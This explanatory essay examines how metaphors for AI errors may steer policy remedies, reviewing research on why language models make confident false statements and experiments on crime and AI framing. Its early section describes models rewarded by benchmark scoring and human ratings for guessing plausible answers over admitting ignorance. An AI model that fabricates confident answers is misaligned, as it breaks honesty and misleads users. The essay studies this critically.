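# How failure metaphors for AI shape what fixes policymakers expect

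## What a failure metaphor is and how it could steer policy

A failure metaphor is a word borrowed from another field, such as medicine or engineering, to describe how an artificial intelligence (AI) system goes wrong. When a chatbot invents a court case, many people say it hallucinated, while others prefer confabulation, also a clinical term. Programmers talk about bugs. Critics call the system a black box when they cannot see or follow how it works, and a stochastic parrot when they think it recombines patterns of words without reference to meaning.

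Legislators and regulators use failure metaphors, and they also demand remedies for AI failures, such as accurate output, disclosure of error rates, tests, repairs, and sometimes the withdrawal of a product. Engineers patch bugs and investigators open black boxes, so an official who adopts one of these terms may come to expect the matching fix. Or the official might have demanded the same fix whatever anyone called the failure. To judge which is more likely, we need to know something about the failure itself. The failure with the most names is the fluent false statement.

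### How a language model produces a fluent falsehood

A large language model is trained on large amounts of text and writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

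A model can get a person's birthday wrong even when nothing in it has broken. The first stage of training, pretraining, fits a model to the patterns in a body of text. Models rarely misspell because spelling follows patterns, but a thousand other people's birthdays don't help a model predict the next one. If a person's birthday appears once in an obituary, or nowhere, the model can learn that a date belongs in that place in the sentence without learning which date. The 364 wrong dates then look as plausible as the right one.

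Kalai and colleagues turned this into mathematics by comparing writing with an easier task, that of sorting ready-made statements into valid and erroneous ones. They imagine a test set, half valid statements and half random errors, and use the model itself as the sorter: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. With V for the number of valid statements, they prove that

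error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

For birthdays, V/E is tiny. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does, and ordinary pretraining pushes it towards zero. A model with a high sorting error must therefore also have a high writing error. Where no pattern exists and the training text omits the fact, the model can sort no better than chance, so its sorting error approaches one half and the bound on writing errors approaches 100 percent. A related result gives a rule of thumb: if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20 percent of birthday facts wrong. These results hold even if the training text contains no mistakes, and models also repeat some of the mistakes that real text contains.

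Other errors have different causes. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Language models process text in chunks rather than letters, which makes it harder to spell out a word. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, counts letters reliably. A better model fixed that failure, but careful reasoning cannot recover a birthday that is missing from the training text.

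A second stage, post-training, could teach a model to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the benchmarks developers use to compare models discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for abstaining and the tenth gives only partial credit. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and an abstention earn zero, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so training on their ratings can reward a model for making up a plausible answer instead of admitting it doesn't know.

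As a fix, Kalai and colleagues propose changing how tests are scored. The test gives a confidence threshold t and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, so guessing has a positive expected score only if the model is more than 90 percent likely to be right.

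Researchers disagree about whether anyone can eliminate such errors, and the answer matters for policy. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can agree with the correct answer on every possible input. If this view is right, regulators can ask developers to manage and disclose errors but not to eliminate them. Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for models fresh from pretraining. A program that answered a fixed list of questions, used a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct answer as a failure, which would include an abstention, while Kalai and colleagues count an abstention as valid. Developers could not comply with a law that required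 a correct answer to every question, but they could comply with a law against unsupported assertions if their models left many questions unanswered. They could build on evidence, also cited in *The System Hallucination Scale*, that models carry usable internal signals of their own uncertainty.

### Five borrowed words

"Hallucination" at first had a positive meaning in computing. *Hallucinating Faces* (Baker and Kanade, 2000) presented a method for sharpening low-resolution pictures of faces. It produced 16 to 64 times as many pixels, and the paper described the added ones as "in effect, hallucinated". During the 2010s researchers began to use the word for errors, such as objects that an image-captioning system reported but the picture did not contain, or translations unrelated to the original. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 brought the word into general use, but it never acquired a settled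 meaning. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched fourteen databases, collected 333 definitions and found no agreement among them. In psychiatry the word means a sensory experience without an external stimulus. A language model has no senses, so the metaphor fits only loosely, though it does capture the fact that the output has no basis.

"Confabulation" is the clinical term for filling gaps in memory with false details, without intent to deceive. Doctors see it in dementia and after brain injury. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation*, are among those who prefer the term for language models, and it does fit the birthday case better. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist* (2026) finds that models resemble patients in filling gaps and seeking coherence, but that the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different. *Detecting hallucinations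 in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature* in 2024, defines confabulations more narrowly, as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random number that starts the process. This definition would cover Kalai's three birthdays but not a popular misconception that a model repeats every time.

Engineers used "bug" as slang for a fault long before computers existed; Thomas Edison used it in an 1878 letter. In software, it usually suggests a mistake in one place that somebody can find and correct. The letter-counting error is fairly close to this, but the birthday error is not, because the training procedure worked as designed and there is no faulty line of code to rewrite.

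"Black box" comes from electrical engineering and cybernetics, where it meant a device that an observer knows only through its inputs and outputs. The term describes the observer's limited view more than any fault in the device. Kalai and colleagues derive their bound without looking inside a model, and their argument does not depend on a particular architecture. Opacity therefore does not explain why the model got the birthday wrong, although it may well prevent a user from telling which answers to trust.

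The linguist Emily Bender and colleagues coined "stochastic parrot" in 2021 ("stochastic" means governed by chance). The phrase describes pretraining well, since a model that has learned how sentences about birthdays are worded, but not the date of a particular person's birthday, is doing roughly what it suggests. It leaves out post-training, how tests are scored, and models' internal signals of uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues also find the related view that models are mere autocomplete unconvincing, because people produce one word at a time too.

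*How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) rejects both clinical words, arguing that chatbot errors should not be described in terms of the human mind. But even a poor description can shape expectations. The table lists what each word might lead a policymaker to expect. Its entries are hypotheses to test against cases.

| Metaphor | Cause it suggests | Who seems responsible | Remedy it suggests |
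|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A disturbance inside a mind-like system | The model more than its maker | Treat the condition, supervise the system, or remove it from service |
| Confabulation | A gap in knowledge, filled without intent to deceive | People who rely on the output unchecked | Human review; reliable documents for the model to draw on |
| Bug | A specific mistake in design or code | The developer | Report, patch, recall |
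| Black box | Workings that are hidden or too complex to follow | Whoever withholds or cannot give an explanation | Disclosure, audits, research into the model's internal computations |
| Stochastic parrot | The basic design, which has no link to meaning | The company that sells it for tasks requiring truth | Limits on use; scrutiny of training data |

The entry on responsibility for hallucination reflects a common complaint. United Nations University published the argument that the word shifts blame from developers to the model, and Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, a survey of recent studies, lists the same shift as an example of what metaphors do. The complaint is plausible, but it is a claim about how an audience assigns blame, and the audience could just as easily blame a company for selling a product that hallucinates.

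### How a word can set a problem

The idea that metaphors shape policy dates back at least to Donald Schön's *Generative metaphor* (1979, reprinted 1993). Schön described metaphor as a way of seeing one domain of experience from the perspective of another. People then use the borrowed perspective to define the problem they try to solve. The Union of International Associations (UIA), in *Generative metaphor and policy-making*, quotes his central claim that the difficulties of social policy "have more to do with problem setting than with problem solving".

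Schön's main example was urban housing. Planners who saw a slum as a disease looked for a cure, which in practice meant clearing it, while those who saw a natural community under threat wanted to protect or restore it. Schön quoted a judge who said a district seemed "possessed of a congenital disease". The remedy in the same passage, as *Metaphor and planning* reports, was to replan the area completely to eliminate overcrowding, outmoded streets and the lack of light and air. According to Schön, the sign of such a metaphor is that the fault and the fix both feel obvious. He thought the metaphor was strongest when nobody noticed it, and he recommended spelling it out and checking where the comparison fails.

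Schön also held that facts cannot settle a dispute between two such views, because each side's metaphor already determines which facts count. This seems too strong for AI errors. Researchers can measure how often a model errs on facts that appear once in its training text, and the rate is the same whether they call the errors hallucinations or bugs. But they cannot determine from that rate how much error a society should accept or who should pay for it.

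In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defines a frame as a way of describing a matter that selects some of its features and makes them more prominent. A frame can define a problem, diagnose its causes, pass moral judgment and suggest remedies. His example was the cold war frame, in which American news presented certain foreign civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned them as atheistic aggressors and recommended support for the other side. A single word rarely does all four. "Bug", for example, identifies a cause and hints strongly at a remedy but carries hardly any moral judgment.

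To show that description alone can change people's choices, Entman cited an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Participants chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the researchers said the first programme would save 200 people for certain, 72 percent chose it over a gamble with the same average result. When they said 400 people would die under the same programme, 22 percent chose it. This change in judgment while the facts stay the same is called a framing effect. The experiment differs from lawmaking, however, because participants chose between two options that somebody else had written.

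Entman himself warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone. His warning has become more relevant as more studies of metaphor have appeared. In *Narrative Frames*, Stone (2026) finds that scholars in different fields mean different things by "frame", and that this confusion leads them to credit frames with effects that the theory does not support.

Matthijs Maas's review *AI is Like…* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023) brought the subject to AI policy. It distinguishes five stages at which metaphors can affect the governance of a technology. They affect innovation, as when the phrase "computer on wheels" helped keep engineers interested in electric cars. They influence which disciplines study a technology's effects, and which of those effects reach the political agenda. Once policymaking begins, they draw attention to some policy tools, so a regulator who calls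 AI a product will think of product safety law. Finally, they influence legislators and courts. Section 230, a US statute, shields online services from liability for content their users post. A chatbot's maker might enjoy some of that protection if judges compare the chatbot to a search engine, but could be liable for its false statements if they class it as a provider of content.

Maas also compiled an atlas of 55 analogies for AI, with the concerns that each brings to policymakers' attention. The atlas includes "black box" and "stochastic parrot", and it lists bugs under AI as software. It leaves out hallucination and confabulation, since it mostly collects names for what AI is, does or brings about, and hardly any for the ways it errs. Maas links "black box" to worries about explanation and accountability, but adds that the phrase can draw attention away from the human decisions behind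 a system and make the system look unalterable. The phrase could therefore be used to demand openness or to excuse inaction.

### Three explanations and four tests

A metaphor steers policy if a different word would have led to a different remedy, given the same facts and existing law. This standard is hard to meet. Suppose a regulator calls an error a bug and orders a repair. The word matches the remedy, but the match could have come about in at least three ways.

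The word may have suggested the remedy, as Schön would expect. Or someone who already wanted the repair may have chosen the word because it made the repair sound natural. Entman gives good reason to take this seriously. He says politicians who seek support compete over frames, and he calls the frame in a news text "the imprint of power". Existing law may instead have supplied the remedy, and would have done so whatever the failure was called. Maas notes that extending an old law by analogy is often easier and cheaper than writing a new one, so an agency with the power to order repairs will tend to order them. These explanations can combine, for instance when a campaigner picks a word to bring a case under a particular statute.

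Documents rarely reveal motives, but they can contain evidence of whether a metaphor suggested a remedy or was used to justify it. One kind of evidence is timing. If a statute contained the remedy before anyone applied the metaphor, the metaphor did not suggest it. Schön's slum case shows that the order can be hard to establish. The judge's comparison to a congenital disease comes from *Berman v. Parker*, a 1954 decision in which the US Supreme Court upheld a redevelopment law for Washington, D.C. Congress had passed that law in 1946, so the judge's comparison cannot have produced the policy of clearance. But the law already referred to "blighted areas". The disease metaphor may have shaped the policy before Congress voted, or planners who already wanted clearance may have found it convenient.

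It also helps to check whether officials who use the same metaphor propose different remedies. If some call AI a "black box" and demand explanations, while others use the same phrase and demand only accurate results, the metaphor did not determine the remedy, though it may have narrowed the options they considered.

The reverse pattern, in which people use different words but propose the same remedy, is stronger evidence against steering. When people who speak of hallucinations, inaccuracies and defects all arrive at the same duty, the duty probably comes from the law or the facts. The scoring reform that Kalai and colleagues propose, for example, rests on the facts. They compare models to students who bluff in exams, and changing the marking scheme fits that comparison, but the arithmetic of expected scores would justify the change without it.

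The last test is whether the text itself links the metaphor to the remedy. Smith and colleagues do this openly when they liken a language model to the left hemisphere of a brain whose right hemisphere no longer keeps it in check, and present human oversight as the missing half. Such a passage is better evidence of steering than a passing mention of a metaphor. Even so, "human-in-the-loop" was already an established approach to medical AI when they wrote, and the analogy may have justified a remedy they would have favoured anyway. Passing mentions also deserve little weight because a legislator may say "hallucination" simply because everyone else does. Entman, following the sociologist William Gamson, observes that once a term is widely accepted, a speaker who uses another risks losing credibility or not being understood.

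None of these tests can show how a decision would have gone with a different metaphor. Experiments come closer by giving randomly chosen groups the same facts with different metaphors. For example, psychologists described crime as a beast to some people and as a virus to others.

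## Crime as a beast or a virus: experiments on metaphor and choice of remedy

### One changed word

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) studied two metaphors that English speakers already use for crime, a beast that preys on victims and a virus that plagues cities. Before testing anything about crime, they asked 28 people what to do about a real virus infecting a city or a real wild beast preying on one. Everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading, while everyone who imagined the beast wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it. If people reason about crime the same way, the virus metaphor should lead them to favour social reform, such as better schools and less poverty, and the beast metaphor should lead them to favour enforcement, such as more police and longer sentences. Making this prediction in advance was important because,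 with hindsight, people can fit almost any remedy to almost any metaphor.

In the first experiment, 485 students read a paragraph about rising crime in Addison, a fictional city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in every neighbourhood, and the rest read that it was a virus infecting the city and plaguing every neighbourhood. Both versions contained the same statistics, including a rise in murders from 330 to more than 500 in three years. The students wrote down what Addison should do, and two coders sorted the answers without knowing which version each student had read. Of the students who read the beast version, 74 percent proposed enforcement, compared with 56 percent of those who read the virus version.

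In the second experiment, the two versions of the report differed by one word. One opened with "Crime is a beast ravaging the city of Addison", and the other replaced "beast" with "virus". Among 253 people recruited online, 71 percent of the beast group and 54 percent of the virus group proposed enforcement. Many had simply asked for more police, who can prevent crime as well as punish it, so Thibodeau and Boroditsky also asked what police officers were for and used the replies to reclassify the proposals. Enforcement then had a majority in the beast group, at 59 percent, but not in the virus group, at 37 percent.

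When the researchers asked which part of the report had mattered most, only 3 percent of readers in the first experiment and 7 percent in the second named the metaphor. Most named the crime figures, which were the same in both versions. This seems to fit Schön's view that a metaphor is strongest when nobody notices it. But as Thibodeau and Boroditsky later acknowledged, people who want to look rational may cite statistics even when something else influenced them.

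Three further experiments tested how the effect works. In one, people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read the report with neither word in it. The two groups proposed enforcement about equally often (64 and 65 percent), so having the word in mind was not enough. In another, people read the report with the metaphor in its first sentence and chose one of four topics to investigate further. Forty percent of the beast group chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22 percent of the virus group. When the metaphor came in the last sentence instead, the difference disappeared. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor affects how people understand what follows. For instance, the report's statement that the city's "defense systems have weakened" could bring to mind either a guard or an immune system. If the same holds for policymaking, a word in a hearing's title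 would have more influence than the same word in the closing remarks, and it might affect which witnesses a committee calls.

In the paper's results, changing a single word in the metaphor apparently affected answers more than political affiliation did. The metaphor shifted answers by 18 to 22 percentage points, while Republicans differed from Democrats and independents by 8 points.

### Choosing from a list

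Legislators usually compare proposals that somebody has already drafted, and a metaphor that brings one idea to mind first might lose its influence once they see the alternatives. To test this, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, gave 939 people across three experiments the one-word version of the report and a list of policies. Everyone could choose street patrols, longer prison sentences, education reform with after-school programmes, or economic welfare and jobs. Two of the experiments added neighbourhood watch programmes with community outreach. An enforcement policy was the first choice of 42 percent of those who had read "beast" and 31 percent of those who had read "virus".

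The metaphor still had an effect, but at 11 points it was smaller than before, and the gap between the parties was now larger. Republicans put enforcement first 55 percent of the time and Democrats 32 percent, a gap about twice as large as the one between the metaphors. The metaphor made no clear difference to Republicans, who were 3 points less likely to choose enforcement after reading "beast". Thibodeau and Boroditsky suspected that this was because Republicans already had firm views on crime, rather than because they were immune to framing in general.

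People's choices depended a good deal on the list of remedies they were given. In one experiment 19 percent of people put enforcement first, and in another 76 percent did. Part of that difference arose because the researchers counted neighbourhood watch as enforcement, although separate raters had placed it near the middle of the scale between reform and enforcement. This coding decision later became the main issue in a dispute.

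The 2013 experiments also gave better evidence that the metaphors influenced people without their noticing. In two of them, people had to fill in the missing word in "Crime is a _____ ravaging the city of Addison". Slightly under half remembered the metaphor or something close to it. Their choices matched the metaphor 54 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for people who had forgotten it. The effect did not depend on remembering the word, though people could have noticed it while reading and forgotten it a minute later.

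### A failed replication and a reply

In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) raised three objections. The report contained other expressions, such as "in good shape" and "regain its strength", that could reinforce either metaphor, so any effect might not come from the opening word alone. Nobody had compared the metaphors with a plain word, or measured readers' preferences before they read the report. Steen and colleagues added a version that called crime a "problem", rewrote the report without the supporting expressions, and in two experiments asked for people's preferences both before and after reading.

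The first experiment was in Dutch, about the real city of Almere, and the other three were in English, about Addison. None showed an effect of the metaphor, with or without the supporting expressions. The first three had only about 250 participants each and could easily have missed a small effect, so the fourth had 1,026. In that experiment, 53 percent of people who read "beast" ranked an enforcement policy first, compared with 55 percent of those who read "virus" and 56 percent of those who read "problem".

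Support for enforcement rose after people read the report, whichever word they had read. Steen and colleagues counted how many of each person's top two policies were enforcement policies. The average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Dutch experiment and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the first American one. They attributed the rise to reading about crime. The facts in the report may indeed have influenced people more than the metaphor, since a sudden surge in crime is a reasonable ground for wanting more police. But some of the rise may come from a change in the question, which asked first about crime in the country's top ten cities and then about the city in the report. No comparison group answered both questions without reading the report.

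Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the problem lay in the coding of neighbourhood watch. In 2011 raters had placed it at 59 on a scale from pure reform (0) to pure enforcement (100). New raters in 2014 placed it at 37, on the reform side, while ratings of the other four policies had hardly changed. They ran the five-policy experiment again with 526 people and combined their results with those of 350 people from the fourth experiment by Steen and colleagues. Under the old coding, a statistical model of the combined data showed "virus" readers favouring enforcement more, the opposite of the predicted effect. Under the new coding, the effect was in the predicted direction, with 34.0 percent of "beast" readers and 29.6 percent of "virus" readers choosing enforcement.

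This support is weaker than it first appears. The difference between those two percentages is not statistically significant when they are compared directly (p is about 0.16). The effect became significant in a model that also included age, sex and party, and that allowed the metaphor to affect men and women differently. On the usual reading of that model, the significant effect is for women, and the estimate for men is close to zero. Nearly all of the difference came from neighbourhood watch, which 32 percent of "virus" readers and 20 percent of "beast" readers put first. Jobs and welfare, a reform policy, was if anything more popular with "beast" readers, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

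A second new experiment avoided the coding problem by offering only two remedies, street patrols and education reform. Among the 521 participants, 61 percent of those who read "beast" chose patrols, compared with 53 percent of those who read "virus". This is the cleanest evidence in the exchange, although the difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.039).

The table gives the percentage of people who favoured enforcement in each experiment.

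| Experiment | Task | Beast | Virus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, several metaphorical words | Propose a solution | 74 | 56 | 18 |
| 2011, one word | Propose a solution | 71 | 54 | 17 |
| 2011, one word at the start | Choose a topic to investigate | 40 | 22 | 18 |
| 2011, one word at the end | Choose a topic to investigate | 31 | 36 | −5 |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013 | Rank four or five policies | 42 | 31 | 11 |
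| Steen and colleagues, 2014, largest experiment | Rank five policies | 53 | 55 | −2 |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, combined data, new coding | Rank five policies | 34 | 30 | 4 |
| 2015, new experiment | Choose between two policies | 61 | 53 | 8 |

The two sides also disagreed about whether a neutral word exists. Thibodeau and Boroditsky showed that people find "problem" less severe and more conventional than either metaphor, so if readers react differently to it, the metaphor may not be the reason. They added that deleting the word does not produce a neutral text either. That is a fair point, but it undermines their 2011 paper, in which they used a report with the word deleted to argue that both metaphors influenced people. It also does not explain why Steen and colleagues found no difference between "beast" and "virus".

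The lack of a neutral word matters less for policy, because we can judge whether "hallucination" influenced an official by comparing its effect with that of words the official might have used instead, such as "confabulation", "error" or "false statement".

This exchange suggests that one word influences people less than party loyalty does. In the 2015 data, the metaphor shifted people's choices by 5 to 7 points, by Thibodeau and Boroditsky's own account, while party shifted them by 10 to 20. The metaphor's effect may well be real when two policies are sharply opposed, but it is so small that reclassifying one policy can hide or reverse it.

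### Results from many experiments

The crime studies all use much the same paragraph about one city. A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, so it depends less on the wording of any one text. Across 91 experiments on political metaphor from 2000 to 2017, with 34,783 participants, metaphorical versions of a message moved people in the expected direction by a Cohen's d of 0.11 compared with non-metaphorical ones. Cohen's d, the usual measure of effect size, is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

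That average combines two kinds of experiment. In 55 experiments, researchers varied metaphorical words, such as "battle" and "attack" in descriptions of politics, and the effect was 0.04. If we picked at random one person who had read the metaphor and one who hadn't, the first would lean further in its direction about 51 times in 100. In the other 36, the metaphor organised the whole message, as when a news story treats an election as a contest of strategies, with or without military words, and the effect was 0.22. But a story about strategy also contains different information from one about the candidates' programmes, which may explain some of the larger effect. A passing use of "hallucination" in a hearing is more like the first kind of experiment than the second.

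Even these modest figures may be too high. Smaller experiments tended to report larger effects, which often happens when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished. The average effect was 0.13 in journal articles and 0.05 in dissertations, conference papers and a book chapter, although that difference was not quite significant. On the other hand, the figures compare metaphors with plain language. Two metaphors that pull readers in opposite directions, as "beast" and "virus" should, could differ more in effect from each other than either does from a plain word. The pool excludes the 2011 crime experiments because they had no suitable plain version for comparison.

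The effect also differed between beliefs and attitudes. In the experiments on metaphorical words, it was 0.27 for beliefs, such as who is to blame or how great a threat is, and 0.03 for attitudes, which include policy preferences. People may accept the view of a problem that a metaphor suggests without changing their minds about what to do.

Most framing experiments show each person one frame, while a legislator usually hears several. The crime experiments provide little evidence about the effect of hearing competing frames. In one, Thibodeau and Boroditsky told 226 people that one city official called crime a beast and another called it a virus, and asked them to guess which policy each official supported. Fifty-seven percent matched both metaphors to the predicted policies, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. So people can recognize what a metaphor implies even when they also see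 a competing one. But Thibodeau and Boroditsky did not ask these participants which policy they preferred themselves, and the two metaphors might have cancelled each other out.

### Why textual analysts report stronger effects

Many scholars study political metaphors by analysing speeches and news reports instead of running experiments. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, compared this work, known as critical discourse analysis, with studies that measure how people respond. Discourse analysts typically reported strong effects in the direction the metaphor suggested, while researchers who measured responses found weaker effects, and found them less consistently.

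Part of the explanation is that the two groups study different metaphors. Discourse analysts take theirs from real politics, and these tend to be more negative and extreme than the mild ones experimenters often write for fictitious situations. A metaphor that a government repeats for years could well have more effect than one word about Addison that people read once. The review also points to a difference in methods. Discourse analysts infer a text's effect on an audience from the text itself, whereas experimenters can test for an effect and find none. Entman warned against inferring effects this way, and anyone who traces a word through hearings and statutes can make the same mistake.

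### More concern, but the same remedies

Wording can change how bad a problem seems without changing what people want done about it. Sahn, Stoker and Lerman's *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions* tested both effects in a survey of 3,510 Americans in January 2020. The survey stated the same fact positively or negatively, without metaphors. For example, it said either that 80 percent of Americans lived close enough to a hospital for adequate emergency care or that 20 percent lived too far away. The other topics were school completion, drinking water and plastic debris in fish.

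Some participants read only about the problem. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who read the negative version reported more anger (3.73 against 3.06) and worry (3.92 against 3.45), judged the problem more serious (4.74 against 4.26), and gave government action a somewhat higher priority (4.57 against 4.29). When the problems were analyzed separately, however, the effect on priority was clear only for fish debris.

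Other participants read about the problem and then about a proposed policy that would cost about 10 billion dollars a year. Some read that the policy would raise the good share from 80 to 90 percent, and others that it would cut the bad share from 20 to 10 percent. The wording made no significant difference to whether they approved of the policy, would sign a petition for it or would volunteer to help. This held for all four topics, even though these participants had also read a positive or negative description of the problem.

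Sahn and colleagues suggest that questions about government lead people to draw on what they already know and believe. Consistent with this, party affiliation was more closely related to the priority people gave to government action than to their anger or worry. The researchers also acknowledge that the policy description was long and that its key wording came near the end, when readers may have been paying less attention. The result also does not show that metaphors cannot affect the choice of remedy. Saying that 20 percent of people live too far from a hospital makes the situation sound worse but does not favour one solution over another, whereas "beast" and "virus" point towards different remedies.

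Changing the stated purpose of a policy can also leave average support unchanged. The experiment in *How framing and crisis saliency can reshape political coalitions* presented identical proposals in six European countries as either climate or energy security measures. Average support did not differ significantly between the two framings, but the effect varied strongly among respondents. This could matter in a legislature, where a proposal may gain some votes and lose others while its average popularity stays the same.

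These results suggest that a failure metaphor could help put AI errors on the political agenda even if it had little influence on the law that followed. Sahn and colleagues quote a 2022 meta-analysis of political framing by Amsalem and Zoizner, which found that framing effects are real but "their nature is conditional". One condition appears to be the kind of response researchers measure.

### Do politicians respond in the same way?

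Nearly all the participants in these experiments were ordinary citizens or students. Framing can also sway politicians, though their advisers, extra time and greater practice at recognising spin might make them harder to influence. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to people outside politics. Framing strongly affected how the politicians weighed risks, and on the whole they were at least as prone to common errors of judgment as everyone else.

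Sheffer and colleagues tested framing in terms of gains and losses, as in Kahneman and Tversky's disease experiment, not metaphors. Their study therefore removes one reason for thinking legislators are immune to framing, but it does not show that "hallucination" or "black box" would change their votes. Sheffer and colleagues also found that politicians held more firmly than other people to policies presented as the status quo, which favours the explanation that remedies come from existing law.

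Unlike experimental participants, legislators also have public positions to defend. The crime metaphors had little effect on Republicans, perhaps because their views were already settled, and many politicians' views on crime are at least as firm. Fewer politicians had firm views on chatbot errors when the words for them came into use. Steen and colleagues also raise the possibility that metaphors influence people only when they need them to understand a subject. Their participants may have understood crime without comparing it to a beast or a virus, but most people know much less about how a language model works.

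## Experiments on how wording changes views of AI

If metaphors mainly influence people who need help understanding a subject, wording should matter more for AI than for crime, and most of all for people new to AI. Most experiments on AI wording study anthropomorphic language, which attributes human abilities or mental states to a machine. "Hallucination" is an example because, in the ordinary sense of the word, only something with a mind can hallucinate.

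Critics of the word worry a lot about blame. United Nations University complains that it shifts blame from developers to the model. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, an opinion article in Scientific American, raises the similar concern that people who attribute agency to a program may stop blaming its programmers and users. Experiments can test whether people do shift blame in this way.

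### Who is to blame for Dr. A.I.?

Grammar alone can affect blame. In an experiment by Fausey and Boroditsky, some people read that a Mrs Smith "toppled the candle" and set a tablecloth alight, while others read that the candle toppled and the tablecloth ignited. The first group blamed her more and held her liable for more money.

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, ran a similar experiment about a machine. They recruited 157 students at the University of South Carolina and analysed the answers of the 122 who finished the study and could recall the story, which was about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous health advice put many patients in hospital. One version made the AI the agent, the grammatical subject that does things, and the other made it an instrument. The students then rated how responsible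 the AI, the company and the patients were, on a scale from 1 to 100, and how much experience they had with AI.

The average ratings did not differ between the two versions, but averages describe these ratings poorly because many students chose the middle or the ends of the scale. Petersen and Almor therefore used regression models that rely on the order of the ratings and account for students' experience with AI. In these models, agent wording lowered ratings of the company's responsibility (p = 0.036). It raised ratings of the AI's responsibility only among students with little AI experience (p = 0.032).

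In Petersen and Almor's study, wording that made the AI the agent did not lead more experienced students to blame the AI more. But it reduced the responsibility they assigned to the company more than it did among beginners (p = 0.015). Petersen and Almor conclude that experience can protect people against this kind of framing, but their results support this only for blame of the AI. They acknowledge this, and suggest that the experienced students accepted the AI's role as agent in the story but were reluctant to blame a machine. The result about the company matters more for policy, because a regulator can fine a company but not a chatbot.

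When the researchers plotted the results, they counted students as "experienced" if they rated their own experience above 20 out of 100. The median rating was 10. A legislator's technical adviser would be far above both numbers.

The results also call for caution because the p-values for wording are close to the usual threshold of 0.05, and Petersen and Almor chose each model from several alternatives. In the model of company blame, the effect of wording and the term for how it changes with experience have opposite signs (z = −2.01 and 2.42), which usually means that the effect shrinks, and may reverse, towards one end of the experience scale. Some students may therefore have blamed the company more when the AI was the agent, which would help explain why the averages were equal. Petersen and Almor argue that 122 participants were enough because the explanatory power of their model of AI blame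 had stopped changing as they added people. But that model also includes experience, which had a much clearer effect than wording, so its stability is weak evidence that the wording effect had stabilised.

Overall, the students held the company most responsible. It received 70 points on average, compared with 49 for the AI and 43 for the patients.

### A larger experiment, before and after reading

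Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave people much more to read and found hardly any effect. They recruited American adults without a background in computer science and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Of these, 718 read seven or eight pages of articles about either large language models or recommendation systems (software that suggests films or products).

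The articles came in two versions. In one, nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other it is "the mechanisms behind them" that nobody fully understands. The editing sometimes changed the substance too. For example, a research team that wanted to stop a superintelligence from "going rogue" in one version was working on "predictable and reliable outcomes" in the other. Such differences should have made an effect easier to find.

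Participants answered questions before and after reading. Hou and colleagues turned the answers into 13 outcomes, including who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, and whether it is good for society. They calculated the effect of wording on each one as

(after − before, human-like version) − (after − before, plain version)

The first survey mattered because the randomly chosen groups differed before they read the articles. On a five-point scale for AI's effect on society, where higher is more positive, people about to read the human-like articles on language models averaged 2.20, and those about to read the plain ones averaged 1.84. Afterwards the averages were 2.33 and 1.97. Both groups had risen by 0.13, so the gap between them was still 0.36. Someone who saw only the second survey might have attributed that gap to the wording.

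A conventional significance test cannot show that wording has no effect, because a high p-value may just mean that the sample was too small. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors instead. A Bayes factor measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another:

Bayes factor for no effect = probability of the data if there is no effect ÷ probability of the data if there is one

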